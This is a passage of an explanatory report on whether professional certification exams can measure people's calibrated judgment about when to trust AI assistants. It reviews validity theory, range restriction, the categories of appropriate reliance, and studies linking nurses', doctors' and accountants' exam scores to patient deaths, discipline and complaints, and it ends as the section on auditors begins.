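# Can certification exams measure calibrated judgment about when to trust AI?

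## What a professional exam certifies and what calibrated trust in AI means

Professional exams decide who may enter an occupation, such as medicine, law or aviation, or carry a title. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) cites 2015 figures showing that more than 1,100 occupations in the United States, covering roughly 30% of workers, require a licence. Employers, regulators and AI companies now want similar proof that a worker can use an AI assistant well and will notice its mistakes. Workers can usually offer a course badge or an exam pass. But using an assistant and noticing its mistakes are different abilities, and it isn't obvious that an exam can measure the second.

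A claims handler at an insurance company has finished an AI course and passed its test. A customer claims for damage from a burst pipe, and the handler asks the company's AI assistant whether the policy covers it. The assistant says it does not, because clause 7 excludes water damage in a home left empty for more than 30 days and the customer was away for 34. A polite letter of refusal follows. Clause 7 exists and the count of days is right, but the customer had paid for an extension, on the last page of the policy, that raises the limit to 60 days. The assistant's answer is therefore wrong, although it reads exactly like the correct answers the handler saw that morning.

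The handler can send the letter or open the policy. To claim that the test predicts which the handler will do, its makers would need evidence that high scorers stop more wrong letters than low scorers in their own jobs, on a busy day, when nobody has warned them to expect an error. They would also need evidence that high scorers let correct letters through, since a handler who distrusts everything would stop the wrong ones too. Such evidence is scarce even for long-established exams, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

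### Licences, certifications and badges

A licensure exam is one that a person must pass to practise an occupation legally. Certification is a credential, usually voluntary, stating that a person has met the issuing body's standard. In American medicine the two are separate. A state medical board issues a general licence to practise medicine. A doctor who wants to be a board-certified plastic surgeon then trains further and passes the specialty board's own exam, though doctors without the certificate may still practise.

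A credential's name is a poor guide to whether it is a licence or a certification. Buckendahl's 2017 overview, *Credentialing*, notes that in many places teachers, public accountants and nurses cannot work without their "certified" or "registered" status, so those credentials function as licences. Margolis and colleagues add that in the technology industry, certification can mean only that someone has mastered a particular company's product.

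Other credentials are more modest. In an assessment-based certificate programme, an organisation teaches a course and then tests what it taught. Buckendahl's example is ServSafe, the US restaurant industry's food safety scheme. Digital badges vary even more, and some conference organisers award them just for attending. The claims handler's credential belongs with these more modest credentials. It may well be good evidence that the handler learned the course, but a licensing board bases its exam on what a practitioner needs to know to do the work safely.

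Whether the law requires a credential also affects what researchers can find out about it. People who fail a licensure exam never practise, so nobody can check whether they would have practised badly. When a certificate is voluntary, researchers can compare its holders with people who practise without it. They lose that comparison when an employer makes an AI certificate a condition of the job. Buckendahl warns that such a requirement turns a voluntary credential into a mandatory one, and that the certifying body may then need to gather more evidence to justify the new use.

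### Four steps from an answer to a decision

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score, so a test can serve one purpose well and another badly. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, compare exams with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors find the blood test useful for monitoring a cancer they have already treated, but they no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often gives a high reading when there is no cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. So when a vendor describes an AI exam as "validated", a buyer learns only that somebody has collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

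The psychometrician Michael Kane (psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities with tests) split the reasoning behind a test score into four inferences. Here they are for an exam in which claims handlers judge AI drafts:

1. Scoring runs from a performance to a score. The mark has to reflect the handler's own judgment. If candidates can paste each question into an assistant and hand in its reply, the mark reflects the assistant.
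2. Generalisation runs from these tasks to similar tasks. A handler who judges ten drafts well should do about as well on ten others.
3. Extrapolation runs from the test to real work. In the exam room the candidate knows that some drafts contain mistakes. The burst-pipe claim turns up in a queue of forty.
4. The decision inference runs from a score to an action. Suppose the insurer lets anyone who passes send refusals without a second reader. Somebody then has to show that those people miss few enough errors for this to be safe, and that the people who failed deserved to lose the task.

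If any one inference fails, the whole argument fails. Kane, Brian Clauser and Joanne Kane, in the chapter after Buckendahl's, advise researchers to focus on whichever inference seems most doubtful.

People's performance on complex work varies a lot from task to task, even when the tasks look alike, so results on one task may generalise poorly to others. In The Bar Examiner's *The Role of Licensure Tests*, Kane describes how the National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to build a reliable bedside exam for medical students. When one examiner watched a student with one patient and another watched the same student in a different situation, the two agreed no more often than chance. The only remedy Kane offers is to observe many tasks.

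For established professions, the bigger worry is extrapolation from exam scores to practice. Exam boards know how to write answer keys, sample the content of a field and estimate how consistent their scores are. But patients' outcomes also depend on teamwork, communication and whether they take their medication, and Margolis and colleagues stress how difficult it is to separate the effect of a doctor's knowledge from these other factors.

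An AI exam has to support the same four inferences. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets them out for an exam in which candidates do job tasks with a live AI assistant. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing this exam as a commercial product, but their own assessment of the evidence is fairly unflattering. All the candidates so far have been simulated. Scoring has some support, because one of 155 runs in which the simulated candidate pasted the task into the AI and submitted its output reached the passing standard. For generalisation, they have shown mainly that one task per skill is too few. For extrapolation, they have drawn the tasks from descriptions of real jobs but have yet to compare anyone's score with a supervisor's view of that person's work.

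Psychometricians disagree about how much extrapolation requires. Kane argues that a licensure exam need not predict anyone's career. It measures competencies that experts consider critical, meaning that a practitioner who lacks them puts clients at risk, but having them doesn't guarantee good performance. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know contract law endangers clients, though knowing it doesn't make someone a good negotiator. Margolis and colleagues put more weight on studies that link exam results to practice, and they hold that exam makers need more evidence as their claims grow more ambitious. They also record Kane's objection that a correlation between a score and a real-world measure just raises the question of whether that measure is any good.

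Kane's position seems right for a test of contract law. It is a much weaker defense of an AI exam that an employer uses as a reason to remove the second reader, because that employer is relying on a prediction that a particular handler will catch the next wrong letter.

### Outcome measures and the candidates nobody sees

To check a prediction, researchers need an outcome measure, a real-world result to compare the score with, such as patient deaths, audit failures or accidents. Good measures are hard to find. Kane observes that the easiest ones to collect for lawyers are income, awards and publications, none of which shows how well clients fared. For the claims handler, the natural measure is the share of wrong drafts that the handler stops. To calculate that share, someone must know which drafts were wrong, which means rechecking files that everyone involved thought were fine.

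Even a perfect outcome measure would leave researchers with a distorted picture, because the exam removes the people they most need to see. Suppose ten trainees sit an exam with a pass mark of 70. Suppose also that there are no licensing rules, so all ten go on to practise, and after a year an auditor counts each one's serious errors. The numbers are invented:

| Exam score | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
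|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 cases | 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The exam distinguishes very well between trainees who make many errors and those who make few. Across all ten trainees, the correlation between score and errors is −0.91, where −1 is a perfect straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. Trainees below the pass mark average 9.4 errors, and those at or above it average 4.2.

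Once the licensing rules apply again, the five trainees who scored below 70 never practise, so researchers see only the right-hand half of the table, where the correlation is an unimpressive −0.36. The exam is as good as before, but most of the evidence for it is gone. A measured correlation weakens when researchers can observe only the people who passed, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

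There is a standard correction. If r is the correlation among those who passed, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those who passed, the estimate for the whole group is

r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

In the example, u is about 1.9 and the corrected correlation is about −0.60, which is closer to the true value but still well short of it. The formula assumes that errors fall with rising scores at the same rate on both sides of the pass mark, but in these invented data they fall faster below it. Nobody can check this assumption in a licensed occupation, because people who failed the exam don't work in it. Kane calls this a serious limitation, because the difference between passing and failing candidates is the main thing anyone wants to know about a licensure exam. Researchers can compare people who passed comfortably with people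 who barely passed.

An AI exam could avoid the problem, at least for a while. An insurer could give it to every claims handler, keep the scores out of decisions about who does what, and spend a few months counting how many wrong letters each person stops, which would fill in the left half of the table.

### Why the pass mark gets most of the precision

A licensing board decides only whether a candidate knows enough to practise without endangering the public. Kane states that licensure does not guarantee excellent service or rank candidates by how good they will be. The board therefore most needs to measure accurately near the pass mark, where a small error can change the result. Confusing a candidate who deserves 85 with one who deserves 95 does no harm, since both pass.

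The choice of questions follows from this. In a common statistical model of test questions, which Peh and colleagues lay out, the information a question gives about a person is proportional to F × (1 − F), where F is the person's chance of answering it correctly. This is largest when F is one half. A question that borderline candidates get right half the time gives 0.25 on this scale for them, but only about 0.05, a fifth as much, for a strong candidate who gets it right 95% of the time. An exam made up of such questions distinguishes well among borderline candidates but poorly among strong ones.

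Some candidates still get the wrong result. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 3 points. A candidate whose true level is 68 will pass about one time in four, and one resit raises the chance of passing at least once to about 44%. Margolis and colleagues note that exam boards know some candidates near the pass mark get the wrong result but cannot tell which ones.

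Employers may want to conclude more from a pass than it supports. To tell which of two certified handlers is better at spotting bad drafts, they need a test that is precise enough across the whole range of scores, as Buckendahl points out, and a minimum-competence exam doesn't have to be. Higher scores also may not mean better work. Kane cautions in The Bar Examiner that once someone has the required level of a competence, more of it does not necessarily improve performance.

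### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

The claims handler needs what automation researchers call calibrated trust. John Lee and Katrina See wrote about it in their 2004 paper *Trust in Automation*, and Peh and colleagues summarise their idea as trust that matches how reliable the automation is in the situation at hand. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the idea to workplaces and industrial settings, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on automated equipment.

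Trust is an attitude, and an exam or an audit can more easily observe behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers reporting experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, and they separate the two carefully. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Another may trust a system mostly because it tends to agree with them. Reliance is what people do with the advice, and appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That gives four possibilities:

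| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The burst-pipe letter is in the bottom row, and a handler who sends it is over-relying on the AI. Under-reliance also harms people, because a handler who rejects a correct draft approving a claim delays the claimant's payment.

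Knowing how often an assistant is right overall is not enough to judge its output in the situation at hand. Suppose the assistant is right about 90 claims in every 100, and two handlers both know this. One accepts all 100 drafts, including the ten wrong ones. The other rejects ten drafts at random, which on average stops one wrong draft and holds up nine good ones. Both would get full marks on an exam question about how often the assistant makes mistakes, but neither can tell which drafts are wrong. Discernment is the ability to tell right AI output from wrong output, case by case. Psychologists who study detection would measure it by comparing how often a person flags wrong outputs with how often they flag right ones.

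Researchers don't all count the four possibilities in the same way. The table records what a person did with the output but not how they decided. A handler who had already read the policy would accept a correct draft without having judged the assistant. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that addresses this, and ten of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. The researchers count only the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. They measure how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. This isolates the influence of the advice much better, but it differs from an office where the draft arrives before the handler has any view of the claim. Also, 20 of the 22 papers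 used novices, so their results may not carry over to people who know the job.

Benk and Sokol raise a more basic problem, which is that judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately requires knowing whether its output was right. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool for advice. It recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and gets hurt. Whether the advice was good depends on what the hiker should have been asking, so an answer key can't settle it. They conclude that calibrated trust is a useful idea for well-defined problems, but that researchers have applied it far beyond them.

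This limits what an exam of discernment can contain. The burst-pipe claim would work as an exam task because the policy determines the right answer. Peh and colleagues use tasks of this kind, with every fact the work needs included in the materials. But much professional judgment concerns cases where experienced people would disagree, and in those cases an examiner has no wrong answer for the candidate to catch.

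### Three kinds of AI knowledge

An exam of "AI skills" might test any of three quite different things. One is tool-operation knowledge: knowing how to use an AI product, for example how to write prompts or choose features. A question might read:

> You want the assistant to answer from the attached policy and nothing else. What should you do? (a) Attach the policy and tell the assistant to use only that document. (b) Ask the same question twice. (c) Ask for a longer answer. (d) Start a new conversation.

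Another is general knowledge of how AI fails, which a person can have without ever having caught a failure:

> An assistant cites a regulation by number and quotes a sentence from it. What do you know? (a) The regulation exists, because it has a number. (b) The quotation is accurate, though the number may be wrong. (c) The assistant may have made up both. (d) The regulation is out of date.

Discernment needs a piece of work and an AI output to judge:

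> The policy excludes "theft from a vehicle left unlocked". According to the police report, the thief broke the rear window of a locked car at night. The assistant has drafted this reply: "Unfortunately we cannot pay your claim, because the vehicle was unattended at the time of the theft." Would you send it? If not, what is wrong with it?

The answers to the first two questions are (a) and (c). The draft about the theft is wrong because the policy excludes unlocked cars and contains nothing about unattended ones. A real exam would mix this draft with others, many of them correct, so a candidate couldn't pass by rejecting everything.

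The claims handler could easily answer the questions about prompts and made-up regulations and still send the burst-pipe letter. Peh and colleagues similarly argue, about tests of AI knowledge, that knowing models make things up is useful but differs from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. Even the theft question is easier than the job, because the candidate knows to look for a fault.

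Testing whether candidates can judge AI output is also slow. A candidate can answer a multiple-choice question about prompts in under a minute, but needs several minutes to read a policy, a police report and a draft. An hour-long exam can therefore include dozens of questions about AI or a handful that require judging its output. Those few tasks are much closer to the work, but with such a small sample, a score depends on which tasks the candidate happened to get.

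## What exam scores predict for nurses and doctors

American nurses must pass the National Council Licensure Examination (NCLEX) before they can work. Registered nurses take one version, and practical nurses, whose training is shorter, take another. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), whose members are the boards that license nurses, writes and runs both. Nurses give patients their drugs and are often the first to notice that something has gone wrong, so they are a good group to start with when studying whether a licensing exam protects the public.

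Most researchers who study the NCLEX have instead tried to predict who will pass it. *NCLEX Pass Rates Lagtime and Retake*, written for NCSBN, reviews many articles of this kind. Some used course grades and practice tests as predictors, and others used test anxiety, family responsibilities or whether the nurse spoke English at home. More recently, *Association Between Academic, Initial Licensure, Employment Factors, and NCLEX-RN Performance* took the same approach to nurses trained in the Philippines. This work helps nursing schools decide which students need more teaching before the exam, but it doesn't show whether nurses who pass easily are safer than nurses who barely pass.

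To test whether NCLEX results predict later practice, researchers could follow nurses who passed at the first attempt and nurses who needed several for ten years, and count disciplinary actions, drug errors or patient deaths. Nobody seems to have published such a study. This is a little surprising, because NCSBN, which develops the NCLEX, also runs Nursys, a national database of nurses' licences and disciplinary records, so it probably has the data to study discipline.

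The exam's design makes the research harder. As NCSBN (2011) explains, a computer re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer, then picks a question the candidate should have about a 50% chance of getting right. It usually ends the exam once it can place the candidate above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence. This is a sensible way to make a pass/fail decision, but successful candidates learn only that they passed, so researchers who want to compare strong nurses with borderline ones have no scores, only the number of attempts.

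To connect its exam to practice, NCSBN's researchers survey what new nurses do at work, tie every question to one of those tasks, and have experienced nurses check that the questions are relevant. This is good evidence that the exam is about nursing, and the approach fits Kane's view that a licensure exam need only test competencies whose absence endangers the public. But it doesn't show that nurses who answer the questions correctly harm fewer patients. NCSBN needs that evidence just as much for the clinical judgment questions it added in 2023.

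Plenty of research exists on nurses and patient deaths. *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?* covers 13 studies of nurse staffing and "failure to rescue", meaning that a patient dies after a complication that staff might have treated. Nine of the 13 found a significant link. Most studies of nurses' education and working environment also found a link. Researchers have compared hospitals by how many nurses they employ and how many of those nurses hold a bachelor's degree, but they have not studied the licensing exam, perhaps because every nurse has passed it.

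There is a little evidence on specialty certification, which is voluntary for nurses. *Nurse Specialty Certification, Inpatient Mortality, and Failure to Rescue* (Kendall-Gallagher et al., 2011) compared surgical patients across 652 American hospitals. Patients' odds of dying within 30 days were about 2% lower for each additional ten percentage points of a hospital's nurses who held both a bachelor's degree and a specialty certificate. Certification without the degree made no detectable difference. Hospitals with many certified nurses may also be better run in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

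Fukuda, Sakurai and Kashiwagi (2020), in *Impact of having a certified nurse specialist in critical care nursing*, reported a much larger effect. They compared 1,988 patients treated in one Japanese intensive care unit before a certified specialist became its head nurse with 1,664 treated afterward. The odds of dying in the unit fell by about half, and the odds of going on a ventilator fell by 80%. These drops are hard to attribute to one nurse's certificate, because the unit changed its leadership and probably much else over five years, and the study had no comparison unit.

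### Doctors' scores and their patients' deaths

Doctors are easier to study than nurses. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps. Step 1 covers the science behind medicine, Step 2 covers clinical knowledge, and doctors usually take Step 3 during residency, their supervised training in hospital. The exam body keeps numerical scores for every test taker, and American hospital records name a responsible doctor for each stay, so researchers can link those scores to hospital stays.

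John Norcini and colleagues compared exam scores with patient deaths in a 2014 study of doctors who had trained abroad, using 60,958 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and for differences among doctors and hospitals. Each extra point on the Step 2 exam was associated with a 0.2% lower risk of death, so one standard deviation, about 20 points, was associated with a 4% lower risk. The doctors had taken the exam roughly a decade before treating these patients.

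A second, broader study by Norcini's group, published online in *Academic Medicine* in 2023, included American graduates. It covered 196,881 hospitalizations, again in Pennsylvania, under 1,765 family doctors and general internists. The patients were treated for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. This time the researchers averaged each doctor's scores across all three Steps. Patients whose doctors had an average score one standard deviation higher had 5.5% lower odds of dying in hospital. Because deaths were rare, the reduction in risk was nearly the same.

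Patients of the same doctor or hospital resemble each other, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data with a model built for such nested groups. They found 6% lower odds of death per standard deviation increase in score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%. The link remained, though the lower end of that interval is close to no effect.

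The best-designed study looked at a different exam, the certification exam that the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) gives to internists who have finished residency. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who treat only hospital inpatients, through 455,120 stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They compared doctors working in the same hospital. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. A score in the bottom quarter was still a pass (Medical Xpress, *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival*, 2024).

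Gray's group has since found much the same with an assessment that doctors take at home. Instead of sitting another long exam, doctors certified by ABIM can answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months for five years. According to ABIM (2025), patients of hospitalists who scored in the top quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. But the doctors had treated those patients in the two years before starting the assessment, and nobody yet knows how well the scores predict later care.

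| Source | Doctors | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norcini's 2014 study | Trained abroad, Pennsylvania | One standard deviation on Step 2 | 4% lower risk in hospital |
| Norcini's 2023 study | 1,765 generalists, Pennsylvania | One standard deviation across three Steps | 5.5% lower odds in hospital |
| Abulela and colleagues | 1,744 doctors from the same data | One standard deviation across three Steps | 6% lower odds in hospital |
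| Gray and colleagues | 6,898 new hospitalists, national | Top quarter against bottom quarter | 8% lower within 7 days |
| ABIM | Over 4,000 hospitalists, national | Top quarter against bottom quarter | 8% lower within 7 days |

The rows use different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. A 5.5% reduction per standard deviation is therefore about 13% between the two quarters, which makes the 8% among new hospitalists the smaller effect. This difference may mean little because the studies used different exams, patients and definitions of death. However, the smaller effect comes from the stricter test, which compares colleagues within the same hospital.

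### Three deaths in a thousand

In the stays that Gray and colleagues studied, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, or 35 in every 1,000. An 8% reduction therefore means about three fewer deaths in the first week for every 1,000 patients treated by top-quarter rather than bottom-quarter doctors. The estimate is 2.8, with a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 4.6. At that rate, about 360 patients would have to see a top-quarter doctor instead of a bottom-quarter one for one more to survive the week.

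At 30 days the relative difference shrinks to 3.5%, but the absolute gap stays about the same, at 3.1 deaths per 1,000 patients, because more patients have died by then (88 in every 1,000). That is what one would expect if the doctor mostly affected survival in the first days and the extra survivors stayed alive. In the open-book study, ABIM reported the same 8% relative reduction, which came to 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 because those patients died more often to begin with.

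A difference of three deaths per thousand stays adds up to many lives across a health system that admits millions of people, so a cheap written test that detects it is worth having. The test is of little use for judging one doctor, though. The 6,898 hospitalists in the data averaged 66 stays each, with about 2.3 deaths within a week. Replacing a doctor in the bottom quarter by exam score with one in the top quarter would lower that by 0.2 deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between two such doctors from its own records, a hospital would have to follow each of them through about 68,000 stays, on the usual statistical conventions.

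An exam of AI judgment would be easier to validate against job performance. If one in ten of an AI assistant's drafts is wrong, an insurer can learn something about a claims handler's judgment by having someone recheck a few hundred files.

### Hospitals, teams and the examiners themselves

Doctors with high scores may end up in better hospitals with healthier patients, so their scores could predict survival even if the doctors themselves made little difference. Abulela and colleagues found that about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying lay between doctors and 12% between hospitals, with the rest due to the patients themselves and to chance. The exam score by itself explained at most 1% of the variation, and no exam of doctors could explain more than the 5% that lay between them. Adding the patient's age, other illnesses and similar facts raised the share explained to 14%.

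Comparing doctors within the same hospital removes much of the confounding, since they share nurses, equipment and neighbourhood. Hospitalists also tend to treat whoever arrives on their shift, so patients have little chance to choose higher-scoring doctors. The comparison doesn't account for where the doctors trained.

In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, Bryan Carmody, a children's kidney specialist who writes about medical training, raises nine objections to Norcini's 2023 study. One is that residency programmes choose applicants partly by USMLE score, so a slightly better score can lead to a better programme, then better teaching and a better job. Carmody suspects that the prestige of a doctor's medical school, or even income in the postcode where the doctor was born, would predict patient mortality about as well.

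How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A licensing board that wants to keep out people who would treat patients badly can use a score that identifies them, even if poor training is the reason. But telling weak candidates to study harder for the exam would help their patients live longer only if the knowledge itself improves care. Exam bodies can easily treat a prediction as evidence of a cause. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) opens by saying that one can "draw a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes, and quotes a co-author saying that the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates" into better results. The study is observational and can't show that. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* makes a similar complaint about the 2014 study, arguing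 that Norcini's team never discussed causation directly but implied it throughout.

Carmody's most basic objection is that many people treat each hospital patient. Colleagues cover nights, specialists advise, radiologists read the scans and intensive care staff take over if the patient gets worse. Carmody argues that if researchers can't credit an outcome to an individual, nothing else about the study matters. That seems too strong. Crediting deaths to the wrong doctor roughly at random would weaken a real association, so the true effect would be larger than the reported one. It would create a false association only if high scorers systematically worked with better teams, as they might at better hospitals, and comparing doctors within the same hospital reduces that problem.

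Some of the other objections are harder to answer:

- The study's authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops the USMLE, and examinees' fees paid for the research. Carmody alleges no misconduct, only that researchers make many choices along the way. As an illustration, 29 teams once analysed a single set of data on whether football referees show more red cards to darker-skinned players, and their estimates ran from slightly fewer to almost three times the odds.
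- Nobody outside has the scores, so nobody outside can repeat the analysis.
- The authors left out every doctor who identified as a hospitalist, in a study of hospital deaths, and did not explain why in a way that satisfied Carmody.
- In the same model, patients of female doctors had 18% lower odds of dying, against about 5% for a standard deviation in exam score. Carmody takes this as a sign that the adjustments had missed something.

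Nobody at the exam body appears to have answered these points one by one. The 2025 reanalysis corrects the statistics to account for nested patients, but it uses the same data, which remain closed, and the research took place within NBME. One of its authors, Alex Mechaber, is the NBME vice president responsible for the USMLE, although the authors declare no conflicts of interest. They also name a bias in the other direction, range restriction, which probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

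The ABIM study includes only hospitalists, which answers the objection about them, and it has the better comparison. ABIM employs several of its authors too. Two exam bodies with different exams and different patients found results of similar size, so a fluke is unlikely. That agreement is weaker evidence against a shared bias, because both bodies had reason to hope for the results they got. An outside team with access to the scores could settle much of the argument.

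Holding a certificate, which is usually all an employer sees, is weaker evidence than scoring well. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review of older studies, describes a study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks. Board-certified doctors gave recommended drugs such as aspirin more often, but their patients were no less likely to die. Two other studies did find fewer heart attack deaths under certified doctors. In the Pennsylvania data, board certification made no significant difference once Abulela's team had accounted for exam scores and other factors.

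### What supervisors noticed

Gray's team also tested whether "milestone" ratings, an alternative to the exam, predict patient deaths. American residency programmes use them to rate each trainee's knowledge, patient care, communication, professionalism and other skills. The raters have watched the trainee with real patients for three years. Seven-day mortality was 2.7% higher among patients of highly rated doctors than among patients of low-rated doctors, a difference well within chance. Ratings of medical knowledge alone, which are meant to measure what the exam measures, did no better.

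ABIM concluded that a standardized exam gives more meaningful feedback than evaluators' subjective judgments, but there are reasons for caution. The confidence interval for the ratings ran from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Each programme also rates its own trainees, so a "high" from a generous programme may mean the same as a "medium" from a strict one, while all candidates face the same exam standard. Even if supervisors judged their own trainees accurately, the differences between those trainees could be hidden in the national data.

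*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* linked supervisors' ratings of doctors' professionalism and communication to patient surveys from the doctors' first year of independent work. Higher-rated doctors got better reviews on every question about behaviour and communication, though the researchers say the connection between ratings and clinical outcomes remains less clear. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that USMLE scores in family medicine predicted later exam scores but had no connection with supervisors' ratings, so the exams and the ratings measure different things.

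### Complaints, discipline and which questions counted

Patient deaths are a crude measure of how well a doctor thinks. Canadian researchers have used finer measures and have also broken exam scores into parts.

Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2002) followed 912 family doctors in Quebec for their first four to seven years of practice. Doctors with higher exam scores sent more women for breast cancer screening and referred more patients to specialists. Those who did well on the questions about drugs were less likely to prescribe something the patient should not have been taking. A 2007 study by Tamblyn's team tracked complaints among 3,424 doctors who took Canada's national clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. In that exam, candidates examine and talk to actors playing patients. About 17% of the doctors later had at least one complaint that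 the regulator upheld after investigation, and most of those complaints were about communication or quality of care. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had a 38% higher complaint rate. Scores on the clinical decision-making part of the written exam also predicted complaints.

Elizabeth Wenghofer and colleagues (2009) used an even more direct measure. Ontario's medical regulator sends experienced doctors to visit practices, read patient records and interview the doctor. Among 208 doctors assessed this way, those in the bottom quarter on the national written exam had more than three times the odds of an unacceptable assessment. The clinical skills exam gave a similar result. With so few doctors, the estimate is very uncertain, and the true odds ratio could be close to 1 or as high as 10. But this outcome is closer to what a licensing board cares about than a death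 on a ward, because an experienced doctor reviewed each doctor's work and asked about the reasons for it.

Monica Cuddy and colleagues (2017) matched the scores of 164,725 American medical graduates to later disciplinary actions by state medical boards. Graduates who scored one standard deviation higher on Step 2, which tests knowledge of patient care, had about 25% lower odds of discipline. After the researchers accounted for Step 2 scores, scores on Step 1, which tests underlying science such as biochemistry, did not help predict discipline.

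British results are similar. In the study of fitness-to-practise sanctions, doctors who did badly in postgraduate exams for general practice and hospital medicine were more likely to be sanctioned by the regulator. Another team's paper, *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates*, covers doctors who trained abroad and qualified for British registration through a test set by the regulator. It stresses the role of language and communication in whether someone refers a doctor to the regulator and whether the regulator then acts.

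The parts of exams that predicted complaints and poor care were therefore mostly the applied ones, in which candidates had to decide what to do for a patient, choose a safe drug, or talk to somebody. Discipline and complaints are imperfect outcome measures, though. Boards also discipline doctors for fraud and sexual misconduct, which knowledge tests aren't designed to detect, and a rude doctor may draw more complaints than a dangerous one.

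Such findings do not settle whether to cap exam attempts. NBME has published research on the risk of discipline among doctors who needed several attempts at the USMLE, which some people see as a reason for a cap. D'Eon and Kleinheksel (2022), in *The Sky Should Be the Limit*, replied that a cap will not reduce disciplinary actions, and NBME's researchers published a response. Boards discipline few doctors, and most people who pass at the third attempt will never face a board, so a cap would exclude many harmless doctors for each harmful one it stopped. However, the British team studying foreign-trained doctors notes that chance plays a growing part in a pass as resits accumulate.

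### Knowledge and judgment

Most questions on these exams describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the best next step. Answering takes knowledge and usually some judgment, and ABIM describes its open-book assessment as a measure of both. When high scorers' patients do better, either knowledge or judgment could be responsible. No mortality study can separate the two, because researchers don't observe the doctors' decisions, only their scores and, years later, which patients died.

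Two findings hint that the exams measure more than recall. Candidates in the open-book assessment could look up facts, and their scores were still associated with deaths, so the score probably reflects knowing what to look for and how to use it. High scorers also ask for help slightly more often. In the 2024 study, top-quarter doctors called in specialists 2.4% more often than bottom-quarter doctors, which is about one extra consultation in every 40 stays. The Quebec family doctors with high scores also referred more patients. People who know more may be better at recognising when a case is beyond them, which is close to the skill needed to oversee an AI assistant. But doctors from well-connected programmes may also consult more because they trained that way.

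For the insurer with the AI assistant, this evidence supports testing claims handlers on insurance. Handlers who know how policies work, and that an extension on the last page can override clause 7, should on average stop somewhat more of the wrong letters than those who don't. The medical evidence suggests a modest effect that is detectable across thousands of people but nearly useless for predicting how one person will do. It gives much less support for testing handlers on AI. Step 1 covers material that every doctor needs, yet its scores didn't improve predictions of discipline once researchers accounted for how candidates did on clinical questions. Testing general facts about language models may well add nothing either.

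A multiple-choice exam also helps candidates in a way that work doesn't, by printing the right answer next to the wrong ones. The handler with the burst-pipe claim gets one answer, already written up as a polite letter, and has to think of the alternative unprompted. None of the exams that predict patients' deaths or disciplinary action against doctors tests whether a person will reject a single plausible answer that someone else has supplied.

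## What exam results predict for accountants and pilots

Accountants and pilots also sit licensing exams, and some features of their work should make it easier to see whether scores predict judgment. Auditors are accountants who examine a company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Much like the claims handler reviewing the AI assistant's letters, they check work that somebody else has prepared and that usually looks fine. Pilots take a flight test as well as a written one, and when a flight goes badly wrong, government investigators record who was flying. Even so, there is less evidence for either group than for doctors.

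### Auditors' scores and their salaries

In many countries only a Certified Public Accountant (CPA), or someone with the local equivalent, may sign an audit. Researchers in Sweden and Finland have obtained individual candidates' exam scores from the authorities and compared them with how well auditors' careers went.

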